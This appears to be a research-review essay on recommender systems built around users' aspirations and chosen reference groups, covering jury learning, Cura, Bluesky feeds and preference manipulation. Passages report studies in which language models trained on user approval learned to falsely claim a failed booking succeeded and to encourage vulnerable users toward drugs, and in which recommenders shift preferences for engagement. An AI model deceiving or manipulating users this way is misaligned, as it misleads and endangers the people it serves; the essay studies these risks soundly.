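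Mara wants a normative group. She wants to learn from fluent readers what is worth reading, and she doesn't need to see how far behind them she is. But *Reference Groups*, Hyman's encyclopedia article, notes that one group can both set standards and serve as a point of comparison, so a feed built to give her the group's standards may also lead her to compare herself with its members. A reference group can also be a single role model, a person whose conduct or judgement the user wants to emulate.

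Morris and Liu (2015), in *Psychological functions of subjective norms*, distinguish peer groups from aspirational groups as sources of norms. Merton had already described how people begin to adopt the norms of a group they hope to join, which he called anticipatory socialisation. A recommender that ranks by an aspirational group's judgements would partly automate this process. It could also correct users' picture of a distant group's norms, which Hyman notes is often hazy or false. For example, Mara may imagine that fluent readers spend their evenings on classic novels, when they mostly vote for football reports and recipes.

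The article also mentions Heinz Eulau's hypothesis that anticipatory socialisation may teach attitudes but not conduct, because aspirants have little opportunity to practise or be corrected. This should lower expectations, since Mara's feed could teach her which novelists fluent readers admire without making her able to read them.

### How a chosen group differs from similar users, friends and experts

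Several kinds of recommender already use other people's judgements. They differ in who selects those people and why.

| Whose judgements count | Who selects them | Reason for the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | Software | They have behaved like the user |
| Friends | The user | The user likes or knows them |
| Experts | The designer | They have credentials or have reviewed many items |
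| Chosen reference group | The user | The user wants to judge as they do |

The same person can appear in several rows. For example, Mara's Peruvian neighbour might be a friend whose taste in videos she finds dreadful, or who reads the kind of things she would like to read.

Ratings from users similar to Mara are evidence of what she would like now. She has adopted her chosen group's ratings as a standard, so they can be right for her purpose even if they predict her clicks badly. If a company tested chosen groups by how well they predicted her behaviour, it would reject the groups furthest from her present habits, including those she most wants to learn from.

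### Critics in place of similar users

The best-known early system of this kind based its recommendations on the ratings of professional critics instead of those of similar users. In *The Wisdom of the Few*, Amatriain, Lathia and colleagues (2009) collected film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and kept 169 critics who had each rated at least 250 of the films in a Netflix dataset. To predict a user's rating of a film, their software found critics whose past ratings resembled the user's and averaged those critics' ratings of the film, giving more weight to the more similar critics.

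Amatriain and colleagues reported that critic-based recommendations were comparable in accuracy to those from ordinary collaborative filtering, and people in a small user study preferred them. A few critics who rate many films also provide cleaner data than thousands of users who rate a few each, and the system can recommend films without comparing users' private histories. *Using only experts for recommendations* (2009), a blog post about the study, suggested that the pool could consist of "possibly your own experts". That would make the pool a chosen reference group, but the formula would also need to change, because weighting critics by their similarity to the user pulls the recommendations back towards the user's present taste. If Mara picked ten fluent readers, the formula would give the most weight to the one who shares her love of celebrity gossip.

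Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) compared experts and ordinary people in more detail in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, using ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux wines by 14 professional critics or publications and 120 amateurs. They hid some of each person's ratings and tested how often an algorithm could predict which of two wines the person had rated higher. For the average amateur, predictions based on critics' ratings were more accurate than those based on other amateurs' ratings by more than three percentage points. Even predictions based on the single most similar critic were more accurate than those based on a group of similar amateurs. Combining critics and amateurs improved accuracy slightly more, provided the algorithm used ratings from at least five people.

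The critics did well partly because they agreed with one another. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.27 among the amateurs. They had also rated about 53% of the wines each, while the average amateur had rated under 5%, so the algorithm could measure their tastes more reliably. Some amateurs still got the best predictions from other amateurs alone. For films, however, Analytis and colleagues report that Amatriain's critics predicted users' ratings slightly less well than a large crowd did. They suggest that anyone with enough time can watch many films, whereas tasting many good wines costs a lot of money.

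ESCP's *When experts beat the crowd* summarises an experiment by Herm-Stapelberg and Rothlauf in which more than 6,000 users of a video service received either experts' recommendations or the system's own. Those who received the experts' recommendations used the service more and came back more often.

These results show that a small group can supply enough information to run a recommender, but not that following a group helps anyone become more like it. The studies measured how well experts predicted existing tastes or how much people watched, and the users didn't choose the experts.

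### Choosing a jury

A group can steer a ranking only if the system can predict its members' opinions of items they have never seen. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed a method for predicting people's opinions about whether a comment is toxic. People often disagree about this. An ordinary classifier learns roughly what most of its human labellers think, while jury learning lets the operator decide whose opinions count.

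It works in four steps:

1. The operator specifies a jury, usually of 12, by assigning seats to individuals or to kinds of people, such as six women and six men.
2. A model predicts how each labeller in the dataset would rate a new comment. It combines a language model's reading of the comment with what the system has learned about the labeller and the groups they belong to.
3. The software draws many juries that fit the specification and averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
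4. It takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

Using the median limits the effect on the verdict if the model is badly wrong about a few jurors. The spread between juries also shows how much the verdict depends on which jurors are selected.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version that used only the labellers' groups, such as gender, race and politics, was off by 0.81, so knowing the individual helped much more than knowing the group. For Mara, this suggests that naming particular people would work better than asking for "fluent Spanish readers", although toxicity ratings may differ from opinions about what to read.

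When 16 moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. This doesn't establish that the new classifications were better, because the moderators' idea of whose views should decide differed from the one built into the old system.

Two extensions would suit a personal feed. With conditional juries, membership depends on the subject, so Mara could have one group for Spanish and another for cooking. With counterfactual juries, the software finds the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. Mara could then see whether a video ranked first because the whole group would like it or because of one enthusiastic member.

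### Cura's predicted upvotes

*Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach to online communities. An administrator picks some members as curators and sets the share of curators whose support a post needs, such as 50%. Other members post and vote as usual. A model predicts whether each curator would upvote a new post, based on its text, its author, the community and other members' votes. If enough curators have upvoted the post or probably would, it appears in the main feed. Otherwise it stays "backstage", where members can still look for it and vote on it. Each new vote updates the predictions, so a post can move between backstage and the main feed.

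Curators have little time but other members vote a lot, so the design uses members' votes to predict what curators would approve. If a member has usually agreed with a curator, that member's upvote raises the estimated chance that the curator would approve. A vote from a troll whose opinions are unrelated to the curators' has little effect.

The researchers collected nearly two million votes from Reddit users who had made their voting public, trained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. On a test set with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, it predicted individual votes with 81.96% accuracy, compared with 65.96% for a model that predicted the majority's vote. Accuracy rose with the number of votes a person had in the training data, from 62% for people with one vote to 73% for those with ten and about 80% for those with more than fifty.

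The choice of curators can change a feed substantially. When curators from a conservative community and a liberal one judged the same political posts, the two groups' predicted approval rates were negatively correlated (−0.34). In a separate experiment, 20 people saw pairs of feeds and guessed which one a named group had curated. They were right 84.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

He and colleagues also measured antisocial posts, such as those with personal attacks or bigotry, in a sample of 1,500 posts from a large community for teenagers.

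| Who decides | Share of posts shown that broke norms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's ordinary voting | 5.60% | 4.49–6.89% |
| All members with at least five votes | 3.51% | 2.36–5.00% |
| Members also active in a lesbian community | 2.48% | 1.39–4.05% |

The last row supports the claim that curation can halve the rate, but it was the best result among four selected groups, so it probably overstates the effect a little. The improvement from counting all members equally is less certain, because its interval overlaps with that of ordinary voting. The test also used old posts. In a live community, people might post differently once they knew what the curators liked, or stop posting if their contributions stayed backstage.

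### A version for one user

Cura gives everyone in a community the same selection. In a personal version, Mara would choose the curators for her feed alone. She would not need a fixed threshold, because the system could rank items by the predicted share of curators who approve. She could also use her group as a filter and rank whatever passes according to her own tastes, as He and colleagues suggest for communities.

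A personal version would have less evidence. Cura's curators vote in the same community as the members whose votes help predict theirs, but Mara's group might include a translator who never votes. Even if the translator did vote, the model would have to learn what those votes mean. An upvote in a translators' forum suggests that a post suits that forum, but the translator might not recommend it to a beginner.

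Consent would also matter more with personal feeds. He and colleagues warn that curators may face harassment for their decisions, and recommend asking for their consent and keeping their votes private. Thousands of strangers could pick the same admired person, and each feed would reveal something about that person's tastes. Requiring several curators and showing only their combined score would reduce this exposure.

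Bluesky, which had more than 43 million users by early 2026, already has much of the infrastructure for a personal version. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains how custom feeds work there. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to an outside server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky doesn't limit what the list contains, so an outside developer could rank posts by the predicted votes of people each user has chosen.

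In practice, users mostly adopt feeds that someone else designed. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) argues that Bluesky's custom feeds are the first widely used example of outsiders supplying a platform's recommendations. It also notes that researchers understand little about who creates these feeds or how the creators maintain them. If Mara pins a feed by a Spanish teacher she trusts, the teacher becomes something like a role model for that part of her reading. She could also pin a stranger's feed, but then she would be adopting the standards of someone she doesn't know.

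Bluesky's Attie, an AI assistant launched in March 2026, builds custom feeds from requests in plain language. Geo News' *What is Bluesky Attie?* reported that it was open only to invited testers at launch. Tech Times' *Bluesky Introduces Agentic AI 'Attie' That Delivers Custom Feeds Based on Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a feed about new console games "from accounts that I follow". Such a request lets users name a group, but the feed shows what the group's members write, and Mara may care more about what they read. A novelist she admires might post mainly about book tours while reading essays that Mara would love.

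A language model could also imitate a role model's judgement from published essays, interviews or reviews, even if the person has never rated a video. Participants in *AI and My Values* could say when an AI persona got them wrong, but a translator whom Mara admires may never learn that software is recommending videos in the translator's name. A developer could at least withhold some of the translator's real recommendations from the model and check whether it picks them out from similar items.

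### How much weight the group should get

Suppose a system predicts that users similar to Mara would give a celebrity clip 5 out of 5 and a Spanish lesson 2. The fluent Spanish readers she has chosen would give the clip 2 and the lesson 5. If the group's weight is w, between 0 and 1, each video's score is:

Score = (1 − w) × similar users' rating + w × chosen group's rating

The clip scores 5 − 3w and the lesson scores 2 + 3w, so the lesson scores higher when w is above one half. The table also includes the invented video of the Peruvian cooks, which both groups would rate 4.

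| Group's weight | Celebrity clip | Spanish lesson | Peruvian cooks | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | Clip |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 4.00 | Clip |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.00 | Cooks |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 4.25 | 4.00 | Lesson |
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | Lesson |

The cooks rank first when the weight is between one third and two thirds. A moderate weight therefore favours videos that suit both Mara's present taste and her chosen standard, if the platform can find any.

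The halfway point for the clip and the lesson depends on the two groups having equally strong opinions. If the fluent readers were milder and gave the clip 3 and the lesson 4, their ratings would need a weight above three quarters for the lesson to beat the clip. Some people rarely give extreme ratings, so a group's influence could depend on its members' rating habits. To deal with this in their wine data, Analytis and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to show how far each was above or below that person's average.

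The weights can also be expressed as seats on a jury of 12. With four fluent readers and eight similar users, the clip wins by 4 points to 3. Replacing three similar users with fluent readers is the smallest change that reverses the result. Mara may find "seven of the twelve people judging your feed read Spanish" easier to understand than a weight of 0.58.

### Role models who are too far ahead

Fluent readers might give a beginner's lesson 5 out of 5, as the example assumes, if someone asked them to judge it for Mara. But a system that learned from their ordinary votes would probably predict a much lower rating, because they have no use for the lesson themselves.

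Suppose the system predicts that Mara's chosen group would rate the lesson 1 and a discussion of a difficult Colombian novel 5, while users similar to Mara would rate the discussion 1. With a group weight of 0.75, the discussion scores 4.00, the clip 2.75 and the lesson 1.25. The system therefore follows the group's preferences and recommends a discussion that Mara can't understand.

Asking members what they would recommend to a beginner would avoid this, but it takes their time, and experts can forget what they once found hard. A platform with old enough records could instead use what the members watched when they were beginners. Some of those videos will have disappeared, and better ones may have replaced the rest.

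Mara could also choose people who are only slightly ahead of her. Hyman's article describes Litwak's idea of a "stepping-stone" group, which people value because it prepares them for the next one. Mara might first follow learners who can manage a simple conversation, then people who read the news in Spanish, and finally the novel readers. A recommender could suggest when to move on. The drawback is that people six months ahead of her haven't yet shown that their route leads to fluency.

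### People who succeeded and people who gave up

Even people who became fluent in Spanish may be misleading role models. If 100 of 1,000 learners became fluent and 900 gave up, the 900 may have done much the same things as the 100.

| Habit | Among the 100 who became fluent | Among the 900 who gave up | Share of people with the habit who became fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched Spanish films | 80 | 720 | 10% |
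| Listened to slow news podcasts | 40 | 90 | 31% |

A system trained only on the fluent group would recommend films first, since twice as many members watched them. But film watchers became fluent no more often than learners in general, 10% of whom succeeded. The podcasts look more promising, but the system could learn this only if it also had the records of people who gave up. The error of studying only people who succeeded is called survivorship bias. Mara can't correct it by choosing her group more carefully, because she is unlikely to know the people who gave up, though a platform might have their histories.

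The comparison still doesn't prove that the podcasts help. Perhaps the most determined learners choose them and would have succeeded anyway. To find out, a platform could recommend podcasts to a random half of its willing beginners and later test everyone's Spanish.

The same problem affects a proposal by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023). They argue that algorithms should stop treating users' behaviour as a reliable guide to what users rationally prefer. One of their suggestions is to train algorithms on real or simulated people who make better decisions or are in a desired state, "such as safer drivers or happier users". They give this suggestion one sentence in a short commentary and report no test of it.

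A system that copies safe drivers copies much of what makes them safe, because safe driving consists largely of what drivers do, such as braking early and keeping their distance. Happiness doesn't consist of watching particular videos, and happy users' feeds may have little to do with their happiness, which may come from good health, secure jobs and close friends. A feed that copied theirs might give a lonely person a stream of holiday videos.

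The proposal also doesn't say who decides which state is desirable. If a company picks happiness, a designer has chosen happy users as the experts. If Mara says she wants to become fluent and the platform finds people who became fluent, the standard is closer to her own, though she hasn't chosen the individuals. She should at least be able to see what kind of people they are and remove some of them.

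### The surgeon who clicks on gossip

Suppose a medical student picks a famous surgeon as a role model, and the surgeon spends most evenings reading celebrity gossip. A system that learns from the surgeon's clicks will recommend gossip to the student. The surgeon's clicks, like the student's own, can be a poor guide to the student's endorsed goals.

Morewedge and colleagues describe the conflict as one between "wants", which are rewarding immediately, and "shoulds", which are better in the long term. They note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. A system that serves the student's goal should therefore learn from the surgeon's more deliberate acts, such as saving articles, citing them or recommending them to trainees. Cura partly does this by using upvotes, although people also upvote jokes on impulse. Deliberate acts can be less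 reliable when others can see them, because the surgeon may recommend articles to make a good impression.

The student could also limit the surgeon's influence to medicine. Hyman observes that people often have several reference groups and let each guide only some of their attitudes. A recommender could ask "Whose judgement about surgery do you trust?", which would produce a more useful answer than "Whom do you admire?"

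The narrower question also helps when a user really admires someone's status. According to the article, people may choose a group to feel part of something more favoured. The student may like the surgeon's fame more than the surgeon's judgement. Someone looking for knowledge may instead choose a group for its expertise without identifying with it, in the way that a farmer can copy a neighbour's better methods without wanting to be like the neighbour. A student who can't name anything the surgeon judges well probably wants the prestige. The student may endorse that goal, but the surgeon's reading list is unlikely to help with it.

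Before settling on a long-term role model, the student could compare twenty articles that the surgeon would probably recommend with twenty that a less famous colleague would. This would show whether the two would recommend different reading or differ only in fame.

### Revealing good and bad role models

People can also choose badly because they can't tell which role models are worth following. *Revealing Positive and Negative Role Models to Help People Make Good Decisions* (Blum, Naggita and colleagues, 2026) studies how someone with more information could help. In the paper's example, a school that can feature only a few speakers at a career day might invite a doctor as a model to follow or a former gang member as a warning.

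In their model, each person knows several possible role models but doesn't know which are good. The planner, here the school, knows all of them and can reveal a limited number. People then pick at random among the role models they know to be good or, if they don't know of any, among those not revealed as bad. The planner wants to maximise the expected number of people who follow a good one.

If the planner can reveal only good role models, a simple "greedy" method works well. At each step, it reveals whichever role model helps the most additional people. Blum and colleagues prove that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, or submodularity. Once Mara knows one good Spanish teacher, learning about a second doesn't improve her chances in the model, so revealing any given role model helps the same number of additional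 people or fewer as the list grows.

When a planner reveals which role models are bad, each one revealed can help the user more than the one before. Suppose Mara follows four online teachers, one good and three bad. The table shows her chance of picking the good one as the planner reveals the bad ones.

| Bad teachers exposed | Chance of following the good one | Gain from the latest exposure |
|---|---|---|
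| 0 | 25% | – |
| 1 | 33% | 8 points |
| 2 | 50% | 17 points |
| 3 | 100% | 50 points |

The first exposure helps Mara little because she learns whom to avoid but not whom to follow. Similarly, Hyman notes that a person who rejects the norms of one group, called a negative reference group, may be left with many others to choose from.

This can mislead the greedy method. Suppose the planner can expose three bad teachers and can't name good ones. Besides Mara, there are three learners who each follow nine good teachers and a different bad one. Exposing a bad teacher to one of these learners raises that learner's chance by 10 points, from 90% to 100%. Mara's first exposure would gain only 8 points, so the greedy method helps the other three, for a total gain of 30 points. Exposing all three of Mara's bad teachers would have gained 75. Blum and colleagues construct cases with n people, where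 the planner can reveal both good and bad teachers, in which the greedy method achieves less than 2/(√n + 2) of the best result. For 100 people, that is under 17%.

They partly restore the guarantee by applying the greedy method to a substitute measure that undervalues later exposures, so that returns diminish again. If nobody knows more than c bad role models, this achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/c of the best possible improvement, or about 21% when c is 3. The ordinary greedy method did much better in their experiments than in the worst cases. On networks they generated from data about adults, students and garment workers, it often matched the best achievable result when people had many role models to choose from.

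A recommender could use the same idea to help Mara pick her group, for example by showing which teachers' students kept learning. But in the model, each role model has one label that applies to everyone, and the planner is assumed to know it. A teacher who prepares students well for written exams could be a poor choice for someone who wants to chat with her neighbour. The platform would have to label teachers separately for each goal and check those labels against the results of all their students, including those who quit.

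## How serving aspirations can harm users and others

A recommender can harm a user even if it has identified her goal correctly. It may gradually change the goal or help advertisers exploit it. Some goals are also dangerous in themselves, and others benefit the user but harm other people.

### Making a goal easier to satisfy

Suppose a platform rewards its recommender for each week in which a user is happy with her progress. One user, Mara, wants to become fluent in Spanish and is happy with her progress about one week in five. If she only wanted to enjoy Spanish songs, she would be happy nine weeks in ten. The recommender could change her goal by showing her four weeks of videos about how pointless fluency is, though she wouldn't be happy with her progress in any of those weeks.

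| Period that counts | Happy weeks if her goal stays the same | Happy weeks if the feed changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 weeks | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 52 weeks | 10.4 | 43.2 |

Changing her goal quadruples the reward over a year. Nobody has to plan this, because software that learns by trial and error keeps doing whatever raises its score.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders trained for long-term engagement have an incentive to change users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. More content may suit those preferences, or people who hold them may engage more. In the paper's simulation, users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender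 could gain engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

The researchers then scored each recommender's choices by users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender trained for | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
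| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with safeguard | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had no value by the users' original preferences. The safeguard in the last row rewards the system for also choosing items that would suit the other two sets of preferences. It worked in the simulation but reduced engagement by about 30%. The high scores of the system with the safeguard are unsurprising, though, because its training rewarded those same scores. The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase engagement, which means the results don't show how often real feeds manipulate users.

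More fundamentally, the safeguard is limited because a random feed is a poor guide to how Mara would develop by herself, and because a system that stays close to her original tastes would hinder a change she wants, such as learning to love Spanish poetry.

Chatbots can also learn to talk people out of their goals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so models learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

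### Which version of the user should judge

After a year of songs, Mara may be content and may approve of what the feed did to her. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases by letting a system's actions change how a person scores those actions. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and gives the first one a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. After three, his scores total +100, so a system that maximizes the total of his scores as he gives them will convert him.

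They compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count and find a weakness in each.

| What the system tries to maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The scores people give at the time | It pays to make people easier to please |
| The scores people would give at the end, looking back | The objections of earlier selves count for nothing |
| The scores of the original self | People can get stuck with old preferences |
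| The scores of the selves people would have become without the system | The system can't help people do better than that |
| Scores at the time, using only actions that leave people's development unchanged | Almost no action may qualify |
| The next score only | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| The scores of one self that designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which self that is |
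| Improvement over doing nothing, by every possible self's scores | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A recommender that holds Mara to a goal she once stated follows the third rule. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how this can go wrong. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. A system that still judged by his original ambition would keep encouraging him however unhappy he became. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same worry about whole societies, where systems that tie people to their past values could slow moral change.

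Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the last rule because following it would so often mean doing nothing. They think AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, and propose limits on that influence. One is on how much conflict a system may create between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. Another is on how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back. But this second limit uses the person's final preferences, so by itself it would allow Bob's conversion. The proposal depends on its other limits, including one on manipulation, to prevent such cases. It is a mathematical sketch that nobody has yet applied to a real feed.

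*Moral Change or Noise* (2025) argues that the right response to a changed preference depends on what caused the change. If Mara gives up on becoming fluent in Spanish because she tried it and found she prefers music, the feed should adapt to her new goal. If she gives up because the feed stopped showing her anyone who enjoys speaking Spanish, the feed should give her new goal less weight.

A platform could protect a user's goal by storing it in her own words and giving the recommender no credit for satisfying a replacement that the feed encouraged. It could also randomly assign some users to get help towards their goals and others to get an ordinary feed. If the first group lowered their goals more often, the help might be discouraging them or teaching them what is realistic, so the platform would have to ask them why they had lowered their goals.

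### Selling to the person someone wants to become

Advertisers have long appealed to people's ideal selves. In *Personal Growth Through Products and Brands*, Kumashiro, Coolsen and Quesenberry (2026) observe that brands often sell visions of who their customers could become, such as Nike's promise of fitness. With a recommender's record of users' aspirations, an advertiser would know which vision to offer each person.

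*Enhancing e-commerce recommendation systems through approach of buyer's self-construal* (Feng, 2023) proposes something similar for online shops. A chatbot would ask shoppers what kind of person they would like to be after buying and using a product, and the shop would use the answers in its recommendations. Feng notes that people thinking about their ideal selves tend to seek luxury products. The paper describes a planned experiment with 500 participants but reports no results.

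Buying something can also take the place of working toward a goal. Kumashiro and colleagues discuss a psychological theory that people buy some products to close the gap, at least symbolically, between who they are and who they want to be. Mara might buy an expensive Spanish course, feel more like a Spanish speaker and never open it, and the seller would still profit.

The evidence that such appeals work is mixed. Kumashiro and colleagues cite research on 167 brands in which people were more attached to brands that matched their actual selves than to those that matched their ideal selves. They also cite evidence that linking a product too openly to a desired identity can put buyers off, because they want to choose that identity for themselves. However, *How persuasive is personalized advertising*, a meta-analysis of 53 experiments, found that personalised ads tend to do better than generic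 ones on both attitudes and intentions, which it attributes to the ads seeming more relevant.

### Persuasion by personalised AI

Personal details seem to make AI models only slightly more persuasive when they argue with people about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Giving the models information about a person, such as their existing opinion and the reasons for it, increased the change in opinion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. Telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to persuade. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

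Results for charity appeals are less consistent. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so an advertiser could get worse results by personalising from a mistaken inference.

A larger danger may be an assistant that people trust but that works for someone else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly chosen a random fifth of the books to be sponsored.

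| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

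Labels made no statistically significant difference to people's choices. Persuasion moved people towards books the researchers had chosen at random, so it can't have worked by finding better matches. However, the stakes were low, and people may resist more when spending their own money on a course or a clinic.

None of these experiments gave the AI a record of the person's aspirations, which might help it persuade them more than knowing their age or party would. The experiments also tested what to say to people, but a record of aspirations helps a seller decide whom to approach and when. A clinic that knows which users have just resolved to look younger can profit even if it sends them all the same ad.

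Persuasion can also affect the values behind a goal. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of invented misdeeds on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot always argued for leniency when the first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, which could explain the change, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out. Their evidence that people didn't notice the persuasion is indirect, since it rests on participants finding the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

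*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for when a system gradually shifts people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions and then appears to serve their wishes. For example, a feed could turn Mara's wish to speak to her neighbour into a wish for a luxury holiday in Peru, and then show her flights because she now wants them.

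Since disclosure labels worked so poorly, a ban on using aspirations for advertising would protect people better. A platform could store goals separately from advertising data or keep them on the user's own device. However, if a user's goal is to learn Spanish, the platform's advertising system could infer much the same goal from the Spanish videos the recommender shows her.

### Chosen groups and look-alike audiences

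Advertisers also use reference groups. To build a look-alike audience, an advertiser gives a platform a list of its customers, and the platform finds other users whose data resembles theirs. Suppose a diet-pill company uploads such a list, and many of its customers watch weight-loss videos late at night. Its ads will then reach other people who do the same, including some who have never told anyone they want to be thinner.

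| | Chosen reference group | Look-alike audience |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the group | The user | An advertiser |
| Why the user is matched with it | She wants to judge as its members do | Her data resembles theirs |
| What it is for | Finding things she would value | Finding people likely to buy |
| Can she change it? | Yes, by editing the list | Seldom directly |

*Digital Voodoo Dolls* (Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme possibility, in which data exchanges between many institutions produce a detailed model of a person. Neither the person nor any single institution can edit the model, so the person can change its predictions only by behaving differently for a long time. This would be especially unfair to people with aspirations, because the predictions would reflect their past behaviour until their behaviour caught up with their aspirations. The paper is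 conceptual and doesn't measure how common such models are.

Advertisers can also use a chosen group to build a look-alike audience. If Mara names three surgeons or three models as people she wants to resemble, an advertiser could ask to reach everyone who named them. Keeping these lists private and out of advertising systems would prevent this, but the accounts users publicly follow still reveal many of the people they admire.

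### Harmful goals and groups

A user may want to become dangerously thin, or may choose members of a violent movement as the standard for their feed. A system built to serve users' goals would serve these efficiently too. If a user picked curators from a community that praises starvation, a model that predicted the curators' votes would find the posts those curators were most likely to admire.

Ordinary feeds already show some of this pattern. In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of teenagers. Among 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw was content that Meta's researchers classed as close to eating-disorder material, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The study couldn't establish whether the posts made the teenagers feel worse or those who already felt bad sought them out. Either answer is worrying for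 a recommender that serves aspirations, because a wish to be thinner would count as a reason to show more of this content.

Evidence on extremist movements suggests that people's own choices matter. Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked Americans' use of YouTube in 2020 and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views about race or gender. These viewers often subscribed to such channels, and YouTube rarely recommended them to people who didn't. The findings are fairly reassuring about feeds leading unsuspecting viewers to extremism, but less so about chosen reference groups, which would give committed viewers' choices more influence.

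Williams and colleagues found that training a chatbot on users' approval can make it dangerous to particular users. Some simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them. It gave everyone else sensible advice, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem.

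The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data with another model helped more, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the 2% share of vulnerable users is an assumption, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable.

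### Who may overrule an endorsed goal

Harm to other people is the clearest reason to refuse to serve a goal. A platform can refuse to help someone join a violent movement without claiming that the person secretly wants something else. Law and published rules should define which goals a platform refuses, because a company that could reject any goal it thought antisocial would have great power over political dissent.

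It is harder to decide whether a recommender should serve goals that mainly endanger the user. Kanwal and Tran point to medical ethics, in which a patient's choice counts for less if coercion or illness produced it. This might apply to someone whose wish to lose weight is a symptom of anorexia. But clinicians assess a patient's capacity to decide by talking to the patient. A recommender that guesses at it from viewing history will make mistakes, because someone who watches many videos about starvation may be ill, recovering or writing a thesis on the subject.

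A platform has less need to diagnose users if its response is mild. It could decline to use extreme weight loss as a ranking target for any user and offer links to help, while still letting users search for lawful material. Secretly replacing a user's goal with one the company prefers would need a much stronger justification, because she couldn't contest a decision she didn't know about. Parents and regulators have a stronger claim to intervene when the user is a child.

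Users may also want to overrule their own earlier instructions. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. She gave the first instruction because she expected to change her mind, so obeying the second at once would make the first useless. Waiting a day before lifting the restriction would respect both instructions better than making it permanent.

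All these rules depend on recognising a harmful goal. According to Reuters, Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the content its researchers considered sensitive for teenagers. Those tools screened for rule violations, and much of this content broke no rules. A dangerous aspiration can be equally hard to spot, because people may describe extreme dieting as discipline or clean eating.

### Reminders of an ideal

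Seeing fluent speakers in her feed every day reminds Mara that she isn't one. Psychologists use the term upward social comparison for judging oneself against people who seem to be doing better. In a 2023 meta-analysis, McComb, Vanman and Tobin combined experiments from 48 articles on upward comparison on social media. On average, seeing people who seemed better off lowered participants' self-evaluations and mood by 0.24 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average participant who didn't see such people would score higher than about 59% of those who did. The effect on body image was somewhat larger, at 0.31.

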